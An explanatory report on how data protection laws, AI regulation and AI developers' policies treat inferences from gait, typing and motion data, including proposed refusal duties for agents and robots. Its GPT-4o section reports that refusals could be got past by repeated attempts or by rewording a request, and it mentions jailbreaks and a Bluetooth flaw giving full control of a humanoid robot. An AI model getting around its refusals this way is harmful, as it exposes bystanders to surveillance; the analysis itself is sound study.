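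Gait analysis is easiest to justify when police are investigating a specific serious crime and other evidence has already led them to a few suspects. It is hardest to justify for scanning crowds, because BRIAR's results imply that nearly all alerts would be wrong. *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* (Kimery, 2026) reports a recommendation that security agencies be required to justify their need for such technology before they acquire it. In Fulton County, that requirement might have led officials to ask who would respond to the wristbands' alarms.

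## How data protection and biometric laws treat gait, typing and motion

Suppose an app uses a phone's motion sensors to record thirty seconds of its owner's walk, then sends the recording and the owner's account name to the developer's servers. The developer could use the recording to confirm that the owner is carrying the phone, to guess their sex and age for advertising, or to predict illness. Few laws treat these three uses alike. Illinois's biometric privacy law, probably the best known in the United States, does not cover any of them.

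### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it covers this recording whatever the developer does with it. The developer must explain how it uses the recording and have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Article 9 also forbids using certain sensitive data, including health data and some biometric data, unless an exception applies. For a private company, the usual exception is explicit consent.

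Article 4(14) sets three conditions for biometric data:

1. They result from "specific technical processing".
2. They relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics.
3. They "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification.

Gait and typing rhythm are behavioral characteristics, but raw sensor readings don't meet the GDPR's definition of biometric data until someone turns them into something like a template. Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely.

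Confirming the phone owner's identity meets all these conditions, because "confirm" includes one-to-one checks. Guessing sex and age does not, because the aim isn't identification and neither trait is on Article 9's list. For those guesses, the developer could claim a legitimate interest and let people object afterwards. Separately, the ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before an app reads information from someone's phone, unless the service they asked for needs it. The developer would therefore probably still need consent, but that rule wouldn't protect someone whose age a shop estimates from camera footage of their walk.

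The GDPR doesn't specify how accurate a system must be before its data "allow" identification. The Wi-Fi system BFId recognized nearly everyone on the day of the recording but almost no one months later, so its stored patterns might count as biometric data at first and later cease to. However, a company that collects data to identify people would find it hard to argue that its system is too inaccurate to do so.

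### Sensitive facts that are only inferred

A prediction of illness is health data under the GDPR, because the preamble includes disease risk and future health in its description of health data. It's less clear whether the recording also counts as health data before anyone makes a prediction from it.

In the leading case, C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on August 1, 2022 that publishing the name of someone's partner counts as processing sensitive data. Such names aren't on Article 9's list, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from them. The case began when the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania refused to comply with a law that required a declaration of private interests, including a partner's name, for publication online.

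Two later rulings went further. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else. A prediction that someone has Parkinson's is therefore sensitive data even if it is wrong.

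Read literally, these rulings could make every step count health data, since step counts help to predict diabetes. The Court may not want to go that far, because anyone can infer sexual orientation from a partner's name, while detecting an illness from thirty seconds of walking requires a suitable model. But that distinction weakens as such models become easier to obtain, and the Court hasn't decided where the limit lies.

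### The AI Act's definition and categories

The AI Act drops the GDPR's third condition, according to Eduverse's copy of the current text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Gait features can therefore count as biometric data even if they are too vague to single anyone out, as long as they are still personal data. The Act regulates AI systems based on what they do with these data.

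The Act regulates **verification** most lightly. Its list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

**Biometric categorization** means using biometric data to assign people to categories. Article 5 bans using it to infer someone's race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban doesn't cover sex, age or health. However, categorization by other "sensitive or protected attributes" is high-risk, so developers must manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight, among other duties.

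Predicting illness from gait probably falls into this high-risk group. Predicting sex or age is less clearly covered. EU discrimination law protects both, but the Act's preamble refers here to the attributes listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include neither. A separate entry makes AI for pricing life and health insurance high-risk whatever data it uses, so an insurer couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that step counts aren't biometric.

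The definition of categorization also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The preamble, reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, gives the example of filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face or body. A fitness app might claim the same exemption for guessing its user's sex to estimate stride length, but the argument would be weak because the app could ask the user instead.

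**Remote biometric identification** means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as their face or gait with a reference database. The EU AI Act bans police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority, although in urgent cases they can get the approval afterwards.

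Other remote identification is high-risk rather than banned. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police from this. This check would work better for faces, which people are used to comparing, than for gait embeddings. Following an unknown protester from camera to camera might not count as identification, because the software compares the protester with footage from minutes earlier, not with a database of known people.

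### When the rules apply

Article 5's original bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and most of the Act's other rules since August 2, 2026. The rules that took effect in August 2026 include a duty to tell people when a biometric categorization system analyzes them (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). The high-risk rules for biometric systems were due to start the same day, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that companies need to follow, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

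The postponement will still matter after 2027. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules apply to systems already in use when they take effect only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A private operator could install a gait identification system in November 2027 and never have to meet the high-risk rules if it made no significant design changes, though the GDPR would still apply.

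### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Of its two bills, only the one on AI has become law. The EU published that law on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The AI law left the definition of biometric data and the original bans unchanged. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, for example to check whether a gait system rejects disabled people more often.

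The bill that would amend the GDPR is still unfinished, so the existing GDPR applies for now. The Council of the EU announced on October 21, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed on their position. The Parliament had yet to adopt one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and final negotiations can't begin until it does. On November 19, a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

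Under the Commission's proposal, data would not be personal merely because someone could use them to identify a person. This might have let a company keep unlabeled gait recordings outside the GDPR by arguing that only others could identify the people in them. The Council rejected the change.

The Commission also wants an exception to Article 9 for biometric identity checks. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* says the check must be necessary and the biometric data must stay under the person's sole control. A gait template stored only on its owner's phone should qualify, while one on our developer's servers probably wouldn't. The EU's data protection authorities support the exception, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, and the Council wants to add safeguards.

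The most disputed change concerns AI. *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, says the Council's text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, "with virtually no restrictions". That claim seems exaggerated for health predictions and identity templates, because a legitimate interest doesn't satisfy Article 9. The objection is much stronger for guesses about sex and age, where Article 9 doesn't apply and weighing the company's interests against the person's is one of the few real limits.

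Article 9 would also get an exception for AI. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) warns that sensitive data could stay in training datasets if removing them is too difficult. An earlier Council draft would require companies to protect such data against any other use, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

### State laws in the United States

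The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the answer depends largely on where the phone's owner lives.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, so it leaves out gait and typing rhythm. This is a serious gap because the law requires written consent and lets people sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. A shop that replaces face recognition with gait recognition would probably no longer have to comply.

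Texas uses nearly the same list in its biometric law. Its newer general privacy law, which the state cites in its case against Allstate, requires consent for biometric data used to identify someone. It defines such data as measurements of "biological characteristics". Gait depends partly on a person's build, so a court might include it, but typing rhythm is a harder case. The law also requires consent for data that reveal a "mental or physical health diagnosis", though a prediction that someone will develop Parkinson's in five years isn't obviously a diagnosis.

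California's Consumer Privacy Act lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" and "gait patterns or rhythms" in its definition of biometric information. The definition originally covered characteristics that can establish someone's identity, but since an amendment took effect in 2023 it has covered only those that a company uses, or intends to use, for that purpose. Our developer's recording is therefore biometric information when it is used to confirm identity, but not when it is used only to guess age.

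California's privacy law counts inferences about a person as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of that person. People can ask to see or delete these inferences and can stop their sale. They can also limit some uses of sensitive data, including health data. But the law mostly lets companies start using data without consent and leaves it to people to object.

Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) gives stronger protection. It names gait and keystroke patterns too, and classifies biometric data as health data even if nobody uses the data to study health. It also covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning, and its definition of "collect" includes "infer". A company must get consent unless it needs the data to provide a product the person requested, and people can sue. The law might cover guesses about sex and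 age from gait, because gait patterns that contain identifying information count as biometric data, whatever they are used for. However, it doesn't protect people in their role as employees.

Colorado law covers unique "behavioral patterns" that companies can process to identify someone. Since July 2025, companies there have needed a written policy and deletion deadlines for such data as well as consent, and the rules also cover employees. The state's privacy regulations also generally require consent to use "sensitive data inferences", which include inferences about physical and mental health but not about sex or age.

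### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

One federal rule does name both gait and "keyboard usage patterns". Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia, and to companies and people connected with them. The rule applies to biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people, or health data of more than 10,000, within 12 months. It bans selling the data and requires security measures for certain other dealings, such as hiring a supplier who has access to the data. It still applies if names are removed or the data is encrypted.

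The rule covers biometric data "enrolled in a biometric system", so it might not cover raw walking recordings, even though the buyer could turn them into templates later. Its purpose is national security, and it gives people no right to refuse an identity check or a prediction within the United States.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) treats biometric and health data as sensitive. A company must have a specific purpose and a real need to process such data, and it must assess the risks beforehand. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent for this processing. Few other jurisdictions give gait as much attention as China, which has a voluntary national standard from 2022 specifically on the security of gait recognition data.

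These rules are roughly as strict as the GDPR for companies but looser for the state. Cameras and identification equipment in public places must serve public security, and other uses of the data need separate consent. Police trials of gait recognition, like those with Watrix's software, would easily meet that requirement. State bodies also don't have to tell people about the use of their data if doing so would hinder the bodies' work. The EU's AI Act at least requires outside approval for live police searches.

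### What each law requires

The table assumes that each law applies to the developer and that the recording comes with an account name.

| Law | Confirming identity | Guessing sex and age | Predicting illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explicit consent or another Article 9 exception | Legal basis, notice and usually a right to object | Explicit consent or another Article 9 exception |
| EU AI Act | No high-risk duties | Notice; possibly high-risk duties from December 2027 | Notice; probably high-risk duties from December 2027 |
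| Illinois biometric law | None | None | None |
| Texas laws | Consent if gait is "biological" | Notice; opt-out from sale and targeted ads | Consent if a prediction is a "diagnosis" |
| California | Notice, access and deletion | Notice, access, deletion and opt-out from sale | The same, plus a right to limit some uses |
| Washington | Consent unless the requested product needs the data | Possibly the same | Consent unless the requested product needs the data |
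| Colorado | Consent, written policy and deletion deadlines | The same if the gait pattern can identify someone | Consent |
| US bulk data rule | Limits on certain foreign transfers | None | Limits on certain foreign transfers |
| China | Usually separate consent | Consent or another legal basis | Usually separate consent |

The law imposes the weakest duties on the traits in the middle column, such as sex and age, perhaps because lawmakers regard them as harmless when most people can see them. But a phone or camera can sometimes infer these traits quite well, which can take away a person's choice to withhold them. For example, someone may have a good reason to leave their age out of an online job application, and a program could still guess it from their typing.

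Most of these definitions also depend on what the data is used for. A developer can store motion data for years under the ordinary rules, and the stricter duties begin only when it builds a template or predicts an illness, by which time the person may have deleted the app. Washington and Colorado partly avoid this problem because their definitions depend on whether the data can identify someone.

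Consent can work for an app's user, but a camera or household robot also records bystanders, such as guests, whom its operator may have no practical way to ask. Identifying each guest in order to request consent would itself require the kind of processing that needs consent.

### Regulating inferences or regulating harm

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law pays too much attention to the data people hand over and too little to what companies infer from it. People can rarely challenge a prediction the way they can correct a wrong address. They give the example of a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data.

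They propose extra duties for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

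The affected person could then challenge the result. For example, if a program rejected a job applicant because her typing suggested Parkinson's, the employer would have to explain why typing rhythm is an acceptable basis for hiring and how often the program is wrong.

A common objection is that courts and regulators would have to decide what is "acceptable" without a clear standard. Companies would also resist revealing their methods, a conflict with trade secrets that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. Reliability is a weak test, because even a Parkinson's score that is wrong about most of the people it flags can help an insurer predict costs. The second condition, which has the least agreed meaning, would have to stop the insurer from using the score.

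In *Data Is What Data Does*, Daniel Solove (2024) argues that lists of sensitive data no longer make sense when companies can infer sensitive facts from almost anything, so the law should regulate according to use, harm and risk. The same Parkinson's score can be used to invite someone to join a drug trial or to raise their insurance premium, and a rule based on the type of data treats both uses as processing health data. Solove's approach could allow the first and restrict the second. It would also cover guesses about age, which most of the lists leave out.

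The main difficulty is proving harm. The drivers suing Allstate have yet to show that anyone paid more, and people scored in secret usually know even less about how they were affected. Solove's proposal includes the risk of harm, so regulators could act before anyone is injured. But someone would still have to estimate that risk, and it would often be the company that profits from the use. A fixed rule such as "no gait templates without consent" is cruder, but an inspector can check compliance by looking at a database. Data stored for a use that seemed harmless can also be used for something else later, if a company sells them or an attacker steals them.

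Solove is more convincing about what the law should cover, because the harm from a gait recording depends heavily on what someone does with it. Wachter and Mittelstadt are more convincing about who should carry the burden of proof, since the company knows which inferences it makes and can test them. A law could combine the two proposals by requiring companies to justify uses such as hiring and insurance in advance, whatever data they start from. It would still need to limit the collection and retention of identifiable movement data, because undisclosed inferences would be hard to discover under either proposal.

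## What AI assistants and robots decline to infer today

Even where the law permits an inference, an AI developer can prevent it by training the model to refuse or by forbidding customers to use the model that way. OpenAI tried the first approach on voices in 2024 and published test results. This is relevant to movement data because a voice, like a walk, can reveal things people didn't mean to communicate.

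### How GPT-4o learned to respond to voices

Voice assistants used to turn speech into text before passing it to a language model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, processed the sound directly. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain that this preserves details a transcript would lose, such as intonation or the presence of several speakers. Processing sound directly also makes it easier to infer someone's identity or emotions.

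OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety, distinguishes three kinds of request:

- *Speaker identification* means working out who someone is from their voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse, unless the words themselves identify the speaker. The model could still attribute a famous quote, so if a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", it should answer Abraham Lincoln.
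- *Ungrounded inference* means guessing something that the audio alone can't establish. OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, intelligence, political views and gender identity. The model should refuse these requests too.
- *Sensitive trait attribution* means inferring something that the audio could plausibly establish, such as an accent or nationality. Here the model should give a cautious answer, for example that someone sounds as if they have a British accent.

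OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the one it released:

| Correct behavior | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifying a speaker when allowed, as with famous quotes | 70% | 83% |
| Refusing ungrounded inferences and answering cautiously about sensitive traits | 60% | 84% |

Training clearly helped, and the second score also rose, so training didn't just make the model refuse everything. But the released version still refused about one in six of the requests it should have answered.

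The last row is hard to interpret because it combines two different tasks. If the questions were split evenly between the two, a score of 84% could mean that the model refused every ungrounded inference and answered only 68% of the other questions properly, or the reverse. The first would be a much better result for privacy.

A 98% refusal rate also protects less against a persistent user than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, a user would have a better than 50% chance of getting at least one within 35 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so a user might need far fewer after finding a wording that works, or might never succeed. The test measures whether the model refuses, not how well it recognizes voices, so any answer could also be wrong.

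OpenAI created test audio by converting text to synthetic speech. It warns that this audio may lack variations in intonation, background noise and overlapping speech, which are all common when a phone records a real conversation.

OpenAI added a second safeguard against a different risk, that GPT-4o might imitate someone's voice. A separate program stopped the conversation if the model's output voice didn't match an approved one. It caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. For speaker identification, the system card lists only the training as a safeguard.

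### When an inference stops being ungrounded

The line between ungrounded inferences and sensitive traits depends on what a recording can reveal, which isn't always obvious. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) treats a speaker's age and gender as ungrounded inferences, and found that the model refused nearly all requests to classify either. But Khan and colleagues predicted speakers' sex from voice embeddings with up to 94.8% accuracy. A voice can't settle a speaker's gender identity, which isn't the same as sex, but it does give grounds for saying whether the speaker sounds male or female.

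If a company refuses to infer an illness from gait, typing or motion data only because the data can't support the inference, it loses that reason once a model can detect the illness reliably. A refusal based on the harm to the person would still make sense.

The same exploration found that GPT-4o usually refused one version of a speaker verification task but answered another that was fundamentally the same. He and colleagues also found its refusals unreliable. The model may have learned to recognize certain ways of asking rather than the task. That would be a serious weakness with motion data, where a request to "compare these two files" may not mention a person.

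These results describe GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the system card for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports much better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. This improvement may also make the model's refusals to identify people more reliable, but it doesn't show how often the model answers an ordinary question about whose voice or walk is in a recording.

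Meanwhile, researchers are testing how well models can tell voices apart. In one task from *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a model has to match a transcribed remark to one of five voices, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In another, it has to identify what else the speaker of a particular word said.

These tasks don't require the model to know anyone's name, and the ability to match voices is useful for taking meeting minutes. But if one participant says "I'm Priya", a model with that ability could attach her name to everything she says afterwards. Developers can't remove the ability without making the model worse at legitimate tasks, so they have to control how the model uses it.

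### Written rules for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the main public document on how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids them to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is available online. This rule has the highest level of authority, so developers and users can't switch it off. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention the privacy rule.

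This rule's examples involve looking up information. The model should provide a mayor's office number but not her personal one, and it should refuse to collect the home addresses of a company's employees. Applying the rule to movement takes some interpretation. If someone uploads a video of a neighbor walking and asks whether he has Parkinson's disease, the model should probably decline, because health is usually private.

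Another rule lets the model translate, summarize or classify sensitive material that the user has supplied, such as a directory of former students with their phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the material. That reasoning doesn't apply to the neighbor, since the user has the video but not the diagnosis. Under the same rule, the model should only output material drawn from what the user provided.

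If the user uploads a video of their own walk, the model has more freedom. It should describe possible causes of a symptom without making a definitive diagnosis, and suggest professional help where appropriate. A video alone doesn't show whether the person in it is the user, so the model would have to rely on what the user says.

The Model Spec also says the assistant should watch people through a live camera and warn a user who is working under unsteady scaffolding. In another example, someone chopping vegetables asks about their technique, and the assistant replies that their grip looks a little loose. A weak grip can have a medical cause, but the assistant is supposed to suggest a video on knife handling. This is a sensible way to treat movement data, because the assistant can respond to the danger without guessing at an illness.

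*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's equivalent, and describes the values and behavior the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training, so it is meant to shape what Claude does for every customer. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, examines the document from a human rights perspective and asks what its failure to name such rights explicitly could mean in areas such as surveillance. A general commitment to good values can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but outsiders have a more definite standard to test against when a right is named.

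OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that people need to understand how AI is treating them in order to question it. Publishing the rules helps users do this, but it does much less for a neighbor whose video a user asks the AI to analyze, because the neighbor sees neither the request nor the answer.

### Written rules for customers

A model often can't tell how someone will use its answer. A request to calculate step length from a file could come from a physiotherapist or from someone tracking an ex-partner. OpenAI says this makes many violations of its usage policies hard to address through the model's behavior, so it addresses them mainly at the system level. The policies bind the people and companies that use the model.

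OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is about as recent, since ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to it, gives November 12 as its effective date. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years older and much shorter. These are their main rules on the inferences in question:

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
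|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying or tracking people | Bans live remote biometric identification in public, and face databases without consent | Bans tracking people by their biometrics or movements without consent, live or from recordings | Bans tracking people without consent, and using biometrics without "legally-required consent" |
| Categorizing people | Bans classifying people by biometric data, including inferring sensitive attributes | Bans using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | No specific rule |
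| Inferring emotions | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it everywhere, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific rule |

OpenAI and Anthropic both borrow from the EU's AI Act, but they have changed the wording in important ways. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, a help page for customers, lists the Act's bans on emotion inference and biometric categorization.

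Anthropic's rule on identification is the clearest for gait because it mentions movements and includes "analysis of previously collected data". It would cover a customer who searched last week's security footage for someone by their walk. OpenAI's specific ban covers only live identification in public, so the relevant rule for that search would be its more general ban on monitoring or profiling people without their authorization.

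Google's rule on biometrics adds little protection where the law doesn't require consent. Illinois's biometric law doesn't cover gait, so the rule wouldn't stop a shop there from using gait templates if no other law required consent. Google's separate ban on tracking could still apply if the shop tracked people, but probably not if it only guessed each visitor's age.

On categorization, Anthropic uses the AI Act's list, which leaves out sex, age and health. Other parts of Anthropic's policy forbid customers from misusing health or biometric data or collecting it without permission, but they don't directly address inferring health from ordinary movement data. OpenAI's rule is much broader and has no exception for consent or medicine. Read literally, it would stop a hospital from using an OpenAI model to look for signs of Parkinson's in volunteers' gait. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this,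 and it can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rule on emotions mentions biometric data, so both could cover Myndoor's analysis of workplace messages, which falls outside the EU ban as the European Commission interprets it. OpenAI's rule appears to forbid such a product even if every worker chose to use it. Anthropic's might allow it, because its policy exempts analysis that people have agreed to, including consumer apps where the user has opted in. But the lawsuits against Allstate show that companies and users can disagree about what counts as opting in.

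Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* governed customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. A 2024 copy barred them from identifying people or verifying their identity by "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics" without special permission. This rule covered gait and typing rhythm, even for logins.

### Exceptions and enforcement

Police and intelligence agencies, the customers most interested in gait recognition, may get different terms. OpenAI requires them to get its approval and rules out mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic bans using its models to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, but it may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Google allows exceptions when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. People who appear in the footage have no say in these companies'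 decisions.

All three companies regulate some decisions separately from the inferences behind them. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before an insurer uses it to price a policy or an employer uses it to reject an applicant. It also requires that the affected person be told that AI contributed to the decision. OpenAI and Google also require human involvement in important decisions about employment and insurance.

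Disclosure would help an applicant who might otherwise never find out that software had scored her. But Anthropic's rule doesn't require the employer to say what the model inferred, so she might learn that AI had screened her application but not that it had analyzed her typing.

The companies can enforce these rules because most customers send requests to the companies' servers. Anthropic monitors use and may warn, restrict or ban a customer, and real-time safeguards can block some answers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated systems and human review. None of the three policies gives figures on how often customers break the rules on biometrics or emotions, or how often the company notices. GPT-4o's test scores can't provide those figures, because they measure how the model responds to requests, not what customers do with the answers.

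Misuse is probably hardest to detect when a model builds a tool instead of making the inference itself. OpenAI (2025) says its o3 and o4-mini models can crop images, search the web and run Python code while they work on a problem. A model with these abilities could write a gait recognition program without seeing a recording of the person the customer wants to find. The program would run on the customer's computer, where the model's developer can't monitor it. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to build or improve surveillance tools, so its rule applies while the tool is being built, when the company might still notice.

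### Robots in the home

Language models can control robots as well as answer questions. A robot in a home needs to sense where people are and how they are moving just to avoid bumping into them.

Anthropic has detailed rules for customers who connect its models to hardware that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to observe the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed and force must work independently of the model so that a bad instruction can't override them.

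These rules don't apply to household devices that operate within the manufacturer's safety limits if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. A small robot vacuum would probably be exempt, but a humanoid heavy enough to knock over a child probably wouldn't be, so its maker would need someone who can watch it work.

This protects people from injury, but it may reduce their privacy. If the owner isn't qualified to supervise the robot, the obvious solution is a remote operator who watches through its cameras. The operator would see the residents and their guests, perhaps undressed or ill. The physical safety rules don't cover how much of the home the operator may see or whether the company may keep the video. Anthropic's privacy and surveillance rules still apply, but their wording is general.

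The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, shows why the software around a model matters too. It has microphones, a depth camera and lidar, and the last two are kinds of sensor that can support gait recognition. The security researchers Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre report in *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025) that the robot sent data about its sensors and software to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. They also found a flaw in its Bluetooth setup that could give an attacker complete control.

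A brief status message every five minutes would contain too little data to recognize someone's walk, but an attacker with complete control could presumably record the sensor data continuously. A language model couldn't prevent this by refusing, because the attacker wouldn't have to ask it anything.

Visitors are in the weakest position. Suppose a robot's owner agrees to let it recognize him by his walk and voice, and a friend comes to dinner. Under Anthropic's policy, the owner's agreement doesn't cover tracking the friend. OpenAI bans live identification only in public spaces, so the friend would depend on the company's general privacy rule. OpenAI's emotion rule covers only work and school, so it wouldn't stop the robot from judging whether she seems unhappy.

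If the robot ran a downloaded model entirely inside the house, less data about the friend might leave the home. But the model's developer couldn't monitor its use, and the owner could retrain the model to answer questions it originally refused.

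## What developers should be required to refuse

Companies can rewrite their own rules at any time, and existing laws leave gaps, especially for health, sex and age. Lawmakers could instead give all developers of AI agents and robots the same few duties. These are four candidates:

1. Do not identify a person who has not enrolled.
2. Do not infer health, emotion or another sensitive trait unless the person observed has asked or a defined safety need exists.
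3. Do not help a user build or run such inference on other people.
4. Do not keep or transmit raw motion data beyond the task.

"Enrolled" has to mean that someone knowingly agreed to let the system store a template, because otherwise a shop could secretly enroll every customer. A "safety need" should mean an immediate danger to life or health, such as a fall or a stroke. The ban on helping users should cover identification as well as traits. It needs an exception for people who have agreed to the analysis, so that a model can help a hospital study how volunteers walk.

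### Precedents for each duty

The EU's data protection board and supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) called for a general ban on using AI to recognize human features, including gait and keystrokes, in public spaces. The proposed ban had no exception for people who had enrolled in a recognition system. EU lawmakers adopted a much narrower ban, which covers only live identification by police and has exceptions.

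**Emotion.** The same opinion called for a ban on inferring emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the two bodies wanted exceptions for health and research. The EU adopted the ban only for work and education. California's AB 1883, signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, comes closest to the wording above. It also covers other data from which someone could infer mental states. Under it, governments should require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis for using such data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. But the recommendation isn't binding (UN News, 2025), and UNESCO's examples are eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance, not gait or typing.

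Attempts to restrict health inferences have been less successful. An earlier California bill, AB 1221, would have banned gait recognition at work and stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' health, according to the law firm Proskauer. GovBuddy's tracking page, *AB 1221* (2026), lists the bill as failed. A California Assembly analysis (2026) shows that in May 2026, AB 1883 still barred employers from making inferences about people based on their gait, but the signed law doesn't. The MIND Act, a bill published by U.S. Senate Democrats, defines a category of data that can reveal emotions or neurological conditions, including signals from wearables, but only orders a study of how to regulate such data.

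The European Commission expects developers, including those of general-purpose AI, to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. This expectation covers only practices the AI Act bans, so it applies to reading employees' emotions but not to predicting their illnesses.

**Raw data.** The GDPR already requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete or anonymize it afterwards. The proposed duty would apply these requirements specifically to raw sensor readings.

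### Five hard cases

The table shows what the duties would mean in five situations:

| Case | Identifying people | Inferring traits | Helping a user | Keeping raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that notices its owner's tremor | Only if the owner enrolled | Respond to the shaking; discuss illness only if the owner has asked | Refuse if a relative asks about the owner's health | Delete once the robot has handed over the cup |
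| Manager who asks an agent who is burning out | The logs already contain names | Refuse | Refuse | Remove exact key timings from the logs |
| Fall detector in a care home | Only residents who enrolled | Detect falls; look for illness only on request | Refuse to analyze a visitor's walk | Keep only what staff need to respond to a fall |
| Bank's fraud check | Only check customers who enrolled | No stress or illness scores without consent | Refuse to build such scores | Keep the template, delete the key timings |
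| A-GE's age check | Unnecessary | Only if the user chooses it | Give the website only the answer | Leave the readings on the phone |

A robot that hands its owner a cup of tea has to measure how the hand is moving, or it will let go at the wrong moment. If the hand shakes, the robot can hold on longer or suggest a cup with a lid, without working out the cause. It's harder to decide whether the robot should mention a tremor that has been getting worse for months, since the owner hasn't asked and a slow change isn't an emergency. The simplest solution is to ask during setup whether the owner wants to hear about such changes. If so, the robot should describe the change and suggest seeing a doctor, but not name a disease, because most warnings about Parkinson's would be false.

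*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, covers two relevant skills. A robot has to decide without being asked whether to step in, and sometimes it should stay out. It must also never tell one resident's secret to the person it is kept from. If a father wants to hide his tremor from his daughter, the robot shouldn't tell her about it when she asks.

Suppose a manager asks an office agent with access to the company's typing logs which employees are burning out. The agent should refuse because the employees haven't asked for this assessment and nobody is in immediate danger. It could instead offer to write an anonymous survey or check the project schedule for teams with too much work.

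But the manager could instead ask whose typing has slowed most since June. That request doesn't mention health or emotion, but the resulting list would serve the same purpose. The refusal therefore has to cover ranking named workers by changes in how they type. Existing law may not settle the matter. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the EU ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings. The same question applies to a general-purpose office agent.

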